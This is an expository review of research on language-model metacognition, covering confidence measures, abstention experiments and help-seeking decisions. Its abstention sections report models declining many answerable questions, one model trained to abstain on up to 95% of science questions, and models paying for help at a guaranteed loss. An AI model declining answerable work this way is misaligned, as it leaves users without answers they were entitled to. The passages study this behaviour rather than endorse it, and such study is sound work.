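AUROC and M-ratio can rank ratings in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the sentiment task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the source task (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean attribute the reversal to Mistral's lower d′, but that explains only part of it. An unbiased ideal observer with finely graded confidence would have an AUROC of about 0.92 at DeepSeek's d′ and 0.83 at Mistral's, a gap of 0.09, whereas the actual gap was 0.14. The rest probably comes from how the models used the rating scale. Outside the sentiment task they did not use the full scale, and Mistral used essentially two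 of its five points. Many right and wrong answers therefore had the same rating, and these ties lower the AUROC. They affect meta-d′ less, because the fit compares the model with an ideal observer that has the same cut-offs.

M-ratios of 0.65 to 0.90 are respectable by human standards, but they may overstate how well the models judge their own answers. The sentences surely varied in difficulty, and mixing easy and hard trials raises the M-ratio of any observer that can tell them apart. Some of the measured efficiency could therefore come from recognising ambiguous sentences, which a reader who never saw the model's answers could also do.

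The lowest ratings appear to show error detection. When DeepSeek and Mistral rated their confidence in a sentiment answer as 1, they were wrong more often than right. A first-order observer whose criterion is midway between the two curves should never be wrong more often than right at any rating. But if the criterion is off-centre, evidence just past it can still favour the other answer, and an observer that bases confidence on distance from its criterion will give such answers its lowest rating. An off-centre criterion is enough to explain the result, which concerns fewer than 2% of trials.

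A two-choice design is of little use if the model makes too few errors. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, 45 invented case descriptions in three prompt formats each and asked whether the patient's cognitive problems pointed to Alzheimer's disease or to depression. The AUROC was 0.876, but the model made only seven errors in 108 trials, all in two of the twelve conditions. In the worse condition, where moderate evidence for Alzheimer's came with conflicting signs, the model was right 44% of the time and its average confidence was 73%. Nazzal treats the M-ratio as exploratory because the model was nearly always right and its ratings covered a narrow range.

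### Why the M-ratio fails on open questions

Researchers have also computed M-ratios for trivia questions, which have no fixed pair of answers. Cacioli did this with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They were Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. Each model answered 5,000 questions from the TriviaQA collection and 3,000 from Natural Questions at each of seven temperatures, for 224,000 trials in total. The confidence signal was the log-probability per token.

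The first version of Cacioli's paper reported M-ratios. A later version withdrew them because, when a task doesn't have two fixed answers, d′ and meta-d′ both come from comparing confidence with correctness. Suppose that 80% of a model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones have a log-probability above some cut-off. Treating these shares as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.37. This d′ already measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ measures the same thing from the same log-probabilities, so the M-ratio comes out near 1 whether the separation is good or bad.

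The ratio moves away from 1 mainly when the log-probabilities of right answers are more or less spread out than those of wrong answers. Cacioli estimated this difference separately and found that the log-probabilities varied more for right answers in Mistral and for wrong answers in the base version of Llama. Ranking the models by this difference gave almost the same order as ranking them by M-ratio (correlation 0.95). The M-ratios therefore reflected the shape of the two distributions, not the quality of monitoring.

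The same objection applies to a claim about quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory. Researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 questions at two levels of precision and computed an M-ratio for each of four subject areas. Arts and literature went from the worst-monitored area, at 0.61, to the best, at 1.54, and geography fell from 1.21 to 0.80. Before finding this, they had trained the model to be more confident in the area that looked weakest, but the training did not improve meta-d′. The type 2 AUROC ranked the four areas identically at both levels of precision. Quantisation may well change the spread of the log-probabilities, but these ratios are not evidence that it changes how well the model can tell which of its answers are right.

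The 2026 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* also rejects meta-d′ for open questions, because the possible answers are practically unlimited. It uses other type 2 measures instead, including the AUROC. Servajean and Servajean do accept that researchers can relabel answers as "correct" and "incorrect" and calculate meta-d′, but warn that its assumptions may not hold.

### How a marking error reversed a result

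Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with Dayan's information measure, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. On TriviaQA, less accurate models seemed to have more informative log-probabilities, with no exceptions among the four models. The third version of the paper, dated July 2026, withdraws this result as well, because the program that marked the answers had made systematic mistakes.

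The program compared each answer with a list of accepted ones. If none matched exactly, it accepted an answer whose letters had a similarity of at least 0.85 to one on the list. This works for short answers but not for full sentences. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a similarity of only about 0.36 to "Canberra", so the program would mark it wrong. A check against 1,200 human judgments found that the program had marked wrong 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

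Cacioli's correction also counts an answer as correct if it contains an accepted answer as an unbroken run of words. This raised agreement with the human judges from 76% to 86%. The table shows the results for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Uncertainty removed, before | Uncertainty removed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 29.2% | 30.0% |
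| Mistral | 42.7% | 56.0% | 32.8% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3 instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 27.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemma-2 | 60.0% | 62.7% | 14.3% | 15.1% |

Most of the change is in Mistral, whose confidence went from the most informative to the third most informative. The rank correlation between accuracy and information weakened from −1 to −0.8 on TriviaQA and is zero on Natural Questions. The original pattern was already fragile, because four models fall into any particular order by chance one time in 24, and the perfect reversal depended on a 0.1-point difference in accuracy between Mistral and the Llama base model.

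An unreliable marker can bias a type 2 measure as well as add noise to it. Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792 after the correction, which suggests that the answers the program had wrongly rejected tended to have low log-probabilities. Low confidence in those answers had therefore raised the original AUROC, even though the program had rejected some of them only because they were long.

Cacioli had seen the problem in an earlier paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), but underestimated it. That paper used the same marking method on three of these models, and a human check found that the method missed 30.1% of correct answers. Cacioli argues that the comparisons are safe because a model gives the same wordy answers at every temperature. That may be a fair defence when comparing temperatures, but not when comparing models that differ in wordiness. Even with the corrected program, a further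 check on seven models found that 18.4% of the rejected answers were right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

Several findings held after the correction. Log-probabilities were informative about correctness in all four models, and on TriviaQA the most informative model's log-probabilities removed about twice as much uncertainty as the least informative model's. The least informative model was Gemma-2 on TriviaQA but Mistral on Natural Questions. Science and technology was the weakest subject area for every model. Raising the temperature made all four models less accurate but hardly changed how informative the log-probabilities were in three of them. In the Llama base model, they became more informative as accuracy fell.

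The most practical finding became stronger. If each model keeps only the half of its answers with the highest log-probabilities, the Llama base model's accuracy rises from 47.8% to 74.0% and Gemma-2's from 62.7% to 80.1%. The ranking of models by accuracy gain exactly matched their ranking by how informative their confidence was. Gemma-2 gained less than the Llama base model but was still more accurate, so a user who wants the most reliable answers should not choose a model by its metacognition alone.

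*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 items, letting them keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. The paper describes an "inverted leaderboard", in which more accurate models monitor themselves worse. It cites as support the inverse link between accuracy and monitoring, a claim Cacioli later withdrew. But the correlation it reports between accuracy and selective withdrawal is 0.16, which is close to no relationship.

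The battery also had scoring problems. In *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), Cacioli applied a method from personality questionnaires, which check for people who answer the same way whatever the question. He reported that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, withdrew its right answers more readily than its wrong ones, but later traced this result to a scoring error. R1 does withdraw 95% of its right answers, but it made only six errors on the relevant items, too few to show whether it withdraws right and wrong answers at different rates.

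Another mistake came from a program that filled in missing data. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models 1,500 multiple-choice questions and had them write a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each answer. The first version reported that the ratings of GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53. But the program had found no rating for 980 of the answers and had entered 50 for each. On the 518 real ratings, the AUROC is 0.80, among the highest of the 33 models.

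### Log-probabilities and written ratings

The trivia study used log-probabilities partly because models use so few different numbers when they write confidence ratings. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for ratings from 0 to 100 on general-knowledge questions, maths word problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. GPT-5.2 gave 42% of its answers a rating of 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, but only 79% of those answers were right.

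Ratings in round numbers can still be informative, since a model could write 70 for doubtful answers and 90 for safe ones. But the models also adapted poorly to unfamiliar scales. When Dai and Wang told the models that 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, their ratings stayed near the top of the range, and the middle 90% of one small Qwen model's ratings covered about 3% of it. On a scale from 3 to 38, about a fifth of that model's ratings fell clearly outside the limits. In the two open models whose token probabilities they examined, multiples of five received over 92% of the probability on the five most likely tokens. Dai and Wang take this as a sign that the ratings partly reflect how often numbers occur in training text.

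Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, on which every model had a higher M-ratio. Llama-4-Maverick, for example, rose from 0.82 to 0.89. This is weak evidence, because the general-knowledge questions had four options and the maths problems had none, so Cacioli's objection applies. Their formulas for d′ and meta-d′ are also the same apart from the cut-off that separates high confidence from low. Their calibration results depend on how answers are grouped by confidence. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's expected calibration error falls from 0.082 to 0.054 on the shorter scale if the groups cover equal ranges of confidence, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 if they contain equal numbers of answers.

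Some of Dai and Wang's other figures cannot all be right. They report a type 2 AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, but its overall accuracy was 78%, almost the same as its accuracy on answers it rated 100. With those accuracies, the type 2 AUROC could be at most about 0.57, even if the rest of its ratings had sorted right from wrong answers perfectly. The bunching of ratings is more credible, since Mistral showed a similar pattern in an independent experiment, using only two points on a five-point scale.

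Log-probabilities avoid the bunching, and Cacioli cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than written ratings did. But log-probabilities are not available for many commercial models, so comparisons that include those models have to rely on what the models write. Log-probabilities also depend on wording, and the marking error shows how easily wordiness can be mistaken for doubt.

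### Comparing models and ways of asking

The atlas has the widest comparison of written ratings, covering models available up to April 2026. The type 2 AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, to 0.806 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.765 and GPT-5.4 at 0.649. These scores are not adjusted for accuracy, which ranged from 39% to 95%, so they measure how useful the ratings are, not how efficiently each model monitors itself. More capable models do not always have more useful ratings. Nazzal likewise found, in an exploratory comparison, that newer or nominally stronger GPT models did not necessarily separate their right and wrong diagnoses better.

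A rise in AUROC can also have different causes, since a newer model may make fewer confident errors or be less confident in the errors it makes. AUROC rose from 0.565 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 in Gemma 4 31B, and from 0.708 in Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 in Opus 4.5. Cacioli looked at the questions that the older model in each pair had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 answered 83% of these correctly, but was about as confident as Gemma 3 in the answers it still got wrong. Opus 4.5 answered only 35% correctly, but its confidence in the remaining errors was about 8 points lower than that of Opus 4.1.

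The atlas also divides the questions into six subject areas. Averaged over the 33 models, ratings were most informative on applied and professional questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.75, and least informative on formal reasoning and natural science, at about 0.66. This roughly matches the trivia study, where log-probabilities were least informative on science and technology. But for a single model, the pattern across subjects is mostly noise. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, the correlation between halves was 0.87 for the models' overall scores but only 0.16 for their subject profiles. Accurate models make few mistakes in any one area, and the typical estimate for one model in one area is based on about 20 errors.

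Twenty of the models had also taken the keep-or-withdraw battery, and the rank correlation between their scores on the two tests was zero. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly everything on the battery, but its written ratings in the atlas had an AUROC of 0.769. Gemma 3 12B's keep-or-withdraw decisions passed Cacioli's check for informative responses, but its written ratings were at chance, with an AUROC of 0.505. The two tests used different questions and different ways of asking, so it is unclear which difference matters more. A low score on one test is not evidence that a model lacks information about its own accuracy, because a different test may reveal it.

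## Do language models decline to answer when they are unsure?

An opt-out test checks whether a language model acts on information about its own accuracy. But a model may also decline because it was trained to be cautious or because the prompt encourages it, and researchers cannot distinguish these cases by counting refusals. They need to know how the model would have answered the questions it declined. They can ask the same question twice, with and without the option to decline, because the model remembers nothing between separate conversations. Hampton, who tested monkeys, could only compare the tests they accepted with other tests that he made them take.

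In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a four-phase experiment. They first measured models' confidence without an option to decline, then added the option, then altered confidence inside the network, and finally told models how confident they had to be to answer.

### Adding a fifth option

The researchers took a thousand questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and gave each one four possible answers. For example, one question asks who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and the options are three people and "Golden Gate". In the first phase, the model had to pick an answer. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave to that answer after temperature scaling, which divides the log-probabilities by a constant. They fitted the constant on another thousand questions so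 that average confidence matched accuracy. They call the scaled probability calibrated confidence.

In the second phase the model saw the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. In fact one of the options was always correct.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the fifth option it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. The less confident it had been in the first phase, the more often it declined in the second. Kumaran and colleagues describe the relationship with a logistic curve:

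probability of declining = 1 / (1 + exp[(C − T) / τ]),

where C is confidence, T is the indifference point at which the model is equally likely to answer or decline, and τ sets how gradual the change is. For GPT-4o, τ was about 20 percentage points, so at 20 points above T it still declined 27% of the time. The researchers put T at about 77%. That figure is doubtful, because the coefficients they print for a curve based on confidence alone imply about 56%.

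They also tested whether something other than confidence could explain the choices. The other predictors were the question's difficulty (how often GPT-4o got it right in 20 runs with the options shuffled), how well a Wikipedia search matched it, and its topic and wording, summarised in ten numbers. Confidence had about ten times the effect on the choices of any of these.

GPT-4o's confidence explained little of its choice to answer or decline. On a pseudo-R² scale, where 0 means predicting no better than a constant guess at the overall rate and 1 means predicting perfectly, confidence alone scored 0.106, difficulty 0.019, wording 0.017 and the Wikipedia match 0.005. Someone who knew only that GPT-4o declines 56.6% of the time would give its actual choice a probability of about 50% on a typical question. Knowing its confidence would raise that to about 54%. The rival predictors were also rather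 weak, since the ten numbers used to represent wording kept only 23% of its variation and the Wikipedia search found nothing for 32% of questions.

### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. If the model declines the questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the rest should rise, as it did for Hampton's monkeys. When GPT-4o cut its coverage to 43.4%, its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Assuming it would have given the same answers in both phases, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right.

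GPT-4o's accuracy if it had answered only the 43% of questions it was most confident about can be roughly estimated, though Kumaran and colleagues do not calculate it. The estimate assumes that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong ones follow two bell curves of equal spread, with the distance between them set by the type 2 AUROC. The paper's main text gives GPT-4o an AUROC of 0.90, which would allow about 94% accuracy, but that AUROC comes from the questions used for calibration. On the thousand main questions it was 0.746, which would allow about 82%.

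The table applies the same estimate to the other three models. The figures in the last column are not results of the study.

| Model | Accuracy when forced to answer | Declined | Accuracy on questions answered | Estimated accuracy if it answered only its most confident questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 86% |
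| Qwen3-Next 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 78% |

All four models did better than they would have by declining at random, but worse than they could have by using their own log-probabilities to decide when to decline. These estimates are approximate, partly because the models reconsidered some answers. For example, GPT-4o's original choice was still its favourite among the four real options on 82% of questions. The researchers also tested a Llama model but left it out of the analysis because it declined to answer only 4% of questions.

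Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, offer a measure of how well a model chooses what to decline. They ran 16 models on factual questions and then asked the declined questions again, this time requiring an answer. Every question thus falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model declined it and whether its answer was wrong. The method assumes that a continuous tendency lies behind each of these outcomes, one to decline and one to err, and finds the correlation ρ between the two that best reproduces the counts. It then converts ρ to a rank correlation, the Refusal Index:

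Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

An index of 1 means that the questions a model is most likely to decline are exactly those it is most likely to get wrong, and 0 means that declining is unrelated to error. By this formula, the four models in the table score between about 0.1 and 0.2, again assuming that they would have given the same answers in both phases.

Pan and colleagues devised the Refusal Index because the usual scores mostly reflect how often a model declines. SimpleQA's own score is 2c/(2 − r), where c is the share of all questions answered correctly and r is the share declined. GPT-4o's score falls from 0.64 to 0.42 when it may decline, even though its answers become more accurate. The researchers prompted five models to decline more or less often and compared the scores at the two extremes on a normalised scale. SimpleQA's score changed by −0.54 on average and the Refusal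 Index by only 0.07. The second average understates how much the index varied, because its changes ranged from −0.19 to 0.42 and partly cancelled out, but the index was still much more stable than SimpleQA's score.

### Steering confidence inside the network

A correlation between confidence and declining does not show that one causes the other, so in the third phase Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model whose internal activity they could change. They selected questions that the model had answered correctly with the fifth option present and calculated the gap between its confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining. They then averaged the network's activity over 25 questions with a large gap and subtracted the average over 25 questions with a small gap. The difference is a direction in the network's activity that should correspond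 to higher confidence.

They then added this direction to Gemma's activity, or subtracted it, while the model responded to 500 new questions. Gemma declined about 28% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. In signal detection terms, steering mainly moved Gemma's criterion for answering and hardly improved its ability to choose which questions to answer.

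The researchers also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Steering could shift probability away from the option to decline and toward the real answers, or it could change the rule that turns confidence into a decision. For each route, they multiplied the effect of steering on the intermediate step by the effect of that step on declining. The shift in probability accounted for −0.55 of the total effect of −0.82, or 67%, and the change of rule accounted for 26%.

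The 67% is less informative than it looks because the measure of redistributed confidence includes the probability of the fifth option. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it declined exactly when the fifth option had the highest probability. The measure therefore partly restates the outcome it is supposed to explain. The steering direction has a similar problem. It comes from the difference between confidence in an answer and confidence in declining, so adding it should push the model away from the fifth option whether or not it represents confidence in the answer.

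A better test would use a direction taken from activity recorded before the model knew that it could decline. Kumaran (2026) ran such a test on Gemma 4 31B in a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. He recorded activity just after the model had answered and derived a direction by comparing answers with high and low verbal confidence. He then removed the part that this direction shared with a similar one for log-probabilities. Steering towards low confidence along the remaining direction made the model decline more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model declined only about 15% of questions to begin with. This is firmer evidence that a state related to confidence influences whether the model declines.

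### Telling the model when to decline

In the fourth phase, the researchers changed the rule for when to answer instead of the model's confidence. They prompted the model to privately estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be correct, and to answer only if the estimate was above a threshold. The threshold ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. If the estimate was not above it, the model was supposed to choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice.

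GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase mattered about as much as the threshold. Adding that confidence to the prediction raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24. Ignoring question difficulty, which made little difference, the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline was roughly

1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to declining when the threshold equalled its confidence. At 80% confidence, DeepSeek came closest, being equally likely to answer or decline at a threshold of 76%. The corresponding thresholds were 67% for Qwen, 54% for Gemma and 46% for GPT-4o. The formula implies that GPT-4o would decline half the time at 54% confidence even with a threshold of zero, which should rule out declining.

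GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 1.1 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the confidence threshold. If the model had followed the instruction with well-calibrated confidence, more than 90% of its answers would have been right at a threshold of 90.

With the original prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma decline most often at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show that it can follow such an instruction, but not that it usually does.

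This phase also shows why the first phase left out the option to decline. When the researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence after giving the threshold instruction, confidence correlated at −0.91 with declining, and the threshold added almost nothing to the prediction. Confidence measured at that point already reflects the instruction, so it cannot be an independent cause of the decision.

### What the decision draws on

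Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its answer from the first phase and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These verbal ratings separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, while calibrated confidence scored 0.63 to 0.75. Yet the ratings helped predict declining in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for calibrated confidence and the other predictors. For GPT-4o, adding the ratings raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215. Verbal and calibrated confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

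To see where calibrated confidence and verbal ratings come from, the researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes used Gemma's activity just before it answered in the first phase. They explained 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence and 39% in verbal ratings. Given the internal activity, knowing one measure added almost nothing to the prediction of the other. The two measures therefore each seem to reflect part of a richer internal state.

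That state predicted whether Gemma would later decline, even after the researchers removed what the two confidence measures explained (AUROC 0.77). It predicted much less well whether the answer was right (AUROC 0.59). Any information it held about correctness beyond those measures did not help predict declining. The researchers conclude that Gemma's decision does not draw on privileged access to correctness, and they do not know what the extra information represents.

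Kumaran's follow-up examined more closely what verbal confidence ratings track. It tested eight models, four of which reason at length before answering. The models answered each question, rated their confidence, and then decided whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Because they always answered first, the answers they withheld could also be marked. In every combination of model and question set, models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

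Across 46 combinations of model, questions, prompt and rating format, verbal ratings predicted the decision to answer or decline better than they predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Log-probabilities predicted the two about equally well. Some gap would appear even if the ratings measured only correctness, because if a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, however poorly they predict correctness. So Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that log-probabilities could explain. In the four models that did not reason at length, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.

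He concludes that a verbal rating mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Part of the agreement between the rating and the decision could have a simpler explanation. Both come from prompts that show the model its earlier answer, whereas the log-probability comes from the prompt that produced the answer. Anything that sways a model when it rereads an answer would affect both the rating and the decision.

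In Gemma 4, a probe on activity just after the answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later withhold that answer, and another predicted with an AUROC of 0.66 whether the answer was correct. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the signal about the decision therefore appears after the model has answered but before it is told that it may withhold the answer.

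### When the option itself invites declining

The prompt in the four-phase study makes refusals harder to interpret because it warns that some questions have no correct answer. A model may then choose the fifth option because none of the other four seems right, rather than because it is unsure. Kumaran's follow-up repeated its tests with a neutral prompt that left out the warning. Models declined less often, but ratings still predicted the decision better than correctness.

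Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, examined how much offering models an option to decline affects their answers. In a version of the paper that covers 2026 models, they gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite a thousand logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion was true or false. When they added the option "Unknown", the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. The largest drop was for GPT-5.4-nano, from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the two puzzle sets. When the researchers asked the declined puzzles again without the option, the models got about 66% right, against 50% for guessing. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the rate of declining by at most 6.2 points.

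Ling and colleagues argue that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstention, but their baseline suggests that imitation is only part of the explanation. The models got about 79% of all the puzzles right when forced to answer, so the ones they declined were harder than average. They also chose "Unknown" far more often on puzzles that the given facts did not settle. In these puzzle sets, "Unknown" is normally a third possible answer, meaning that the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. A model that picks it wrongly may be making a type 1 error about the puzzle without reporting any doubt about itself. When asked why they had chosen "Unknown", the models attributed the choice to the puzzle 95% to 100% of the time.

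On ordinary four-choice questions, no model chose the same option more than 7.4% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano declined just 5.6% of one set of reasoning questions, though it got only half of them right. The models in the four-phase study declined 27% to 82% of four-choice questions that were no harder for them. These were different models, but the gap suggests that the cautious wording of that study's prompt accounts for much of their declining.

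Training can also produce a habit of declining to answer. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, studied small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. After further training on examples of refusals, some chose an option to abstain on up to 95% of science questions, although it was never the right choice. When the option was removed, these models answered as accurately as the original model. Without this comparison, a researcher could have mistaken the habit for ignorance.

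*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests models on questions they ought to decline because the questions lack necessary information, rest on a false assumption or have no agreed answer. Results ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions to almost no correct refusals on a medical set, and large models did only slightly better than small ones. A forced-answer baseline makes little sense here because most of these questions have no correct answer. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model detects a flaw in the question, which it could do by reading carefully, without any information about what it knows.

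## Do language models weigh their confidence against the stakes?

How sure someone needs to be before acting depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with the alternative. Being 70% sure is usually enough for a quiz contestant to give an answer, but a pharmacist who is 70% sure of a dose should look it up.

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, and a model can either answer or consult an expert. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p points on average. If the expert is right with probability a and consulting always deducts w points, consulting earns a − w on average. The model should consult only if a − w is greater than p. With an expert who is 80% accurate and a deduction of 0.1, consulting earns 0.7 points on average, so a model that is 60% sure should consult and one that is 75% sure should answer. If the deduction rises to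 0.3, both should answer. If it is 1.5, the model can decide to answer without knowing how sure it is, because consulting scores −0.5 even when the expert is right, while a wrong answer of its own scores 0.

### Paying for help at a loss

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on 2,291 four-choice questions. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), a fixed fee (0, 0.1 or 0.2 points) and a waiting cost (six levels from 0 to 1.5 points), giving 54 conditions. The w in the rule is the fee plus the waiting cost. The researchers measured confidence with a separate prompt that did not mention the expert, using the same calibrated log-probabilities as Kumaran and colleagues in their four-phase abstention study.

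Under the rule, a model should never ask an expert at the highest waiting cost, but the seven models asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of those trials. A model should never ask at a waiting cost of 0.8 either, because asking the best expert is then worth only 0.15 points and a model's confidence in the most likely of four options is at least 25%. The models still asked on 20.3% to 96.2% of those trials.

Raising the penalty for waiting from 0 to 0.1 should have made models ask for help 10 to 16 percentage points less often, but four models asked 12 to 14 points more often. The expert's stated accuracy had little effect. With no penalty for waiting, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 points, but the actual changes ranged from −4.3 to +5.6 points.

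Yet lower confidence predicted asking in all seven models. When waiting carried no penalty, they asked on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52% in their most confident tenth. The points deducted for help and the quality of that help had little effect on how often they asked. The prompt's wording may be part of the reason. Five of the seven asked more often when the prompt merely added that the expert replies after 0 seconds, with no points deducted, so any sentence about waiting may make a model more likely to ask.

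To find out where the calculation goes wrong, You and colleagues dropped the quiz questions and stated every number in the prompt, including the model's own chance of being right. The models picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But they chose the action with the higher expected score on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, when always asking or always answering would have been correct on 50%. Once the prompt gave both expected scores, they chose correctly on 83.4% to 99.7%. The models therefore struggled mostly with working out a − w, and much less with comparing the result with p. Supplying the scores doesn't work well in practice, because on real questions a table of expected scores made the models' own answers 5.6 to 35.6 points less accurate.

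Fine-tuning worked better. You and colleagues measured regret, the expected points a model loses by choosing the worse action. Across three models and three training methods, fine-tuning cut regret on new questions by 59% to 87%. But it also made the choices less consistent. The researchers had built groups of three conditions that differed in the expert's accuracy and costs but had the same a − w, so a model should make the same choice in all three. The share of groups with mixed choices rose from 5–10% before training to 11–31% after.

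A model that always asks is perfectly consistent, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. Two control models, one trained with a single fixed waiting cost and the other on prices that did not match the correct choices, gave mixed choices in fewer than 1% of groups because they almost never switched between asking and answering. The properly trained models had learned to respond to the price, but their choices still depended partly on what made up the price.

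The seven models are far from the strongest available, and You and colleagues had selected models that asked for help between 5% and 95% of the time when it was free. They also ran a simpler version on 46 models from nine developers. At the highest cost, 28 of these clearly asked for help on more than 5% of questions, including 16 that asked on more than half. There was no firm evidence that the other 18 asked on more than 5%.

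### Stated risk and the decision criterion

Servajean and Servajean tested a simpler kind of caution. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 the same two-choice tasks as in their confidence study, but some prompts warned that one answer carried a high risk. A cautious observer should give the risky answer only when the evidence for it is strong, which means moving the criterion c. If higher values of the evidence favour answer B over answer A, a warning about A should lower c and a warning about B should raise it.

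| Model | Task | c with a warning about A | c with no warning | c with a warning about B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | −0.63 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | Source | −1.21 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | Missing word | −1.43 | −0.03 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | Sentiment | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek | Source | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek | Missing word | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Mistral | Sentiment | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
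| Mistral | Source | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Mistral | Missing word | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

GPT-5 moved its criterion a long way in the right direction every time. DeepSeek and Mistral usually moved theirs in the right direction too, but by less. Two of the warnings given to them had no detectable effect (the one about A for DeepSeek on the missing-word task, and the one about B for Mistral on the source task), and three more had effects too small or uncertain for Servajean and Servajean to call meaningful.

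GPT-5's d′ on the source task was about 2.3 in the confidence study. At that d′, moving c from −0.13 to −1.21 reduces the chance of wrongly answering A from about 10% to 1%, and raises the chance of wrongly answering B from about 15% to 52%. GPT-5 must mostly have given up the A answers for which its evidence was weakest. If it had become this cautious by changing a random 44% of its A answers to B, d′ would have fallen to about 1.5, but Servajean and Servajean found no clear change in d′ between these two conditions. They also found no clear change in d′ in 23 of the 27 comparisons between conditions.

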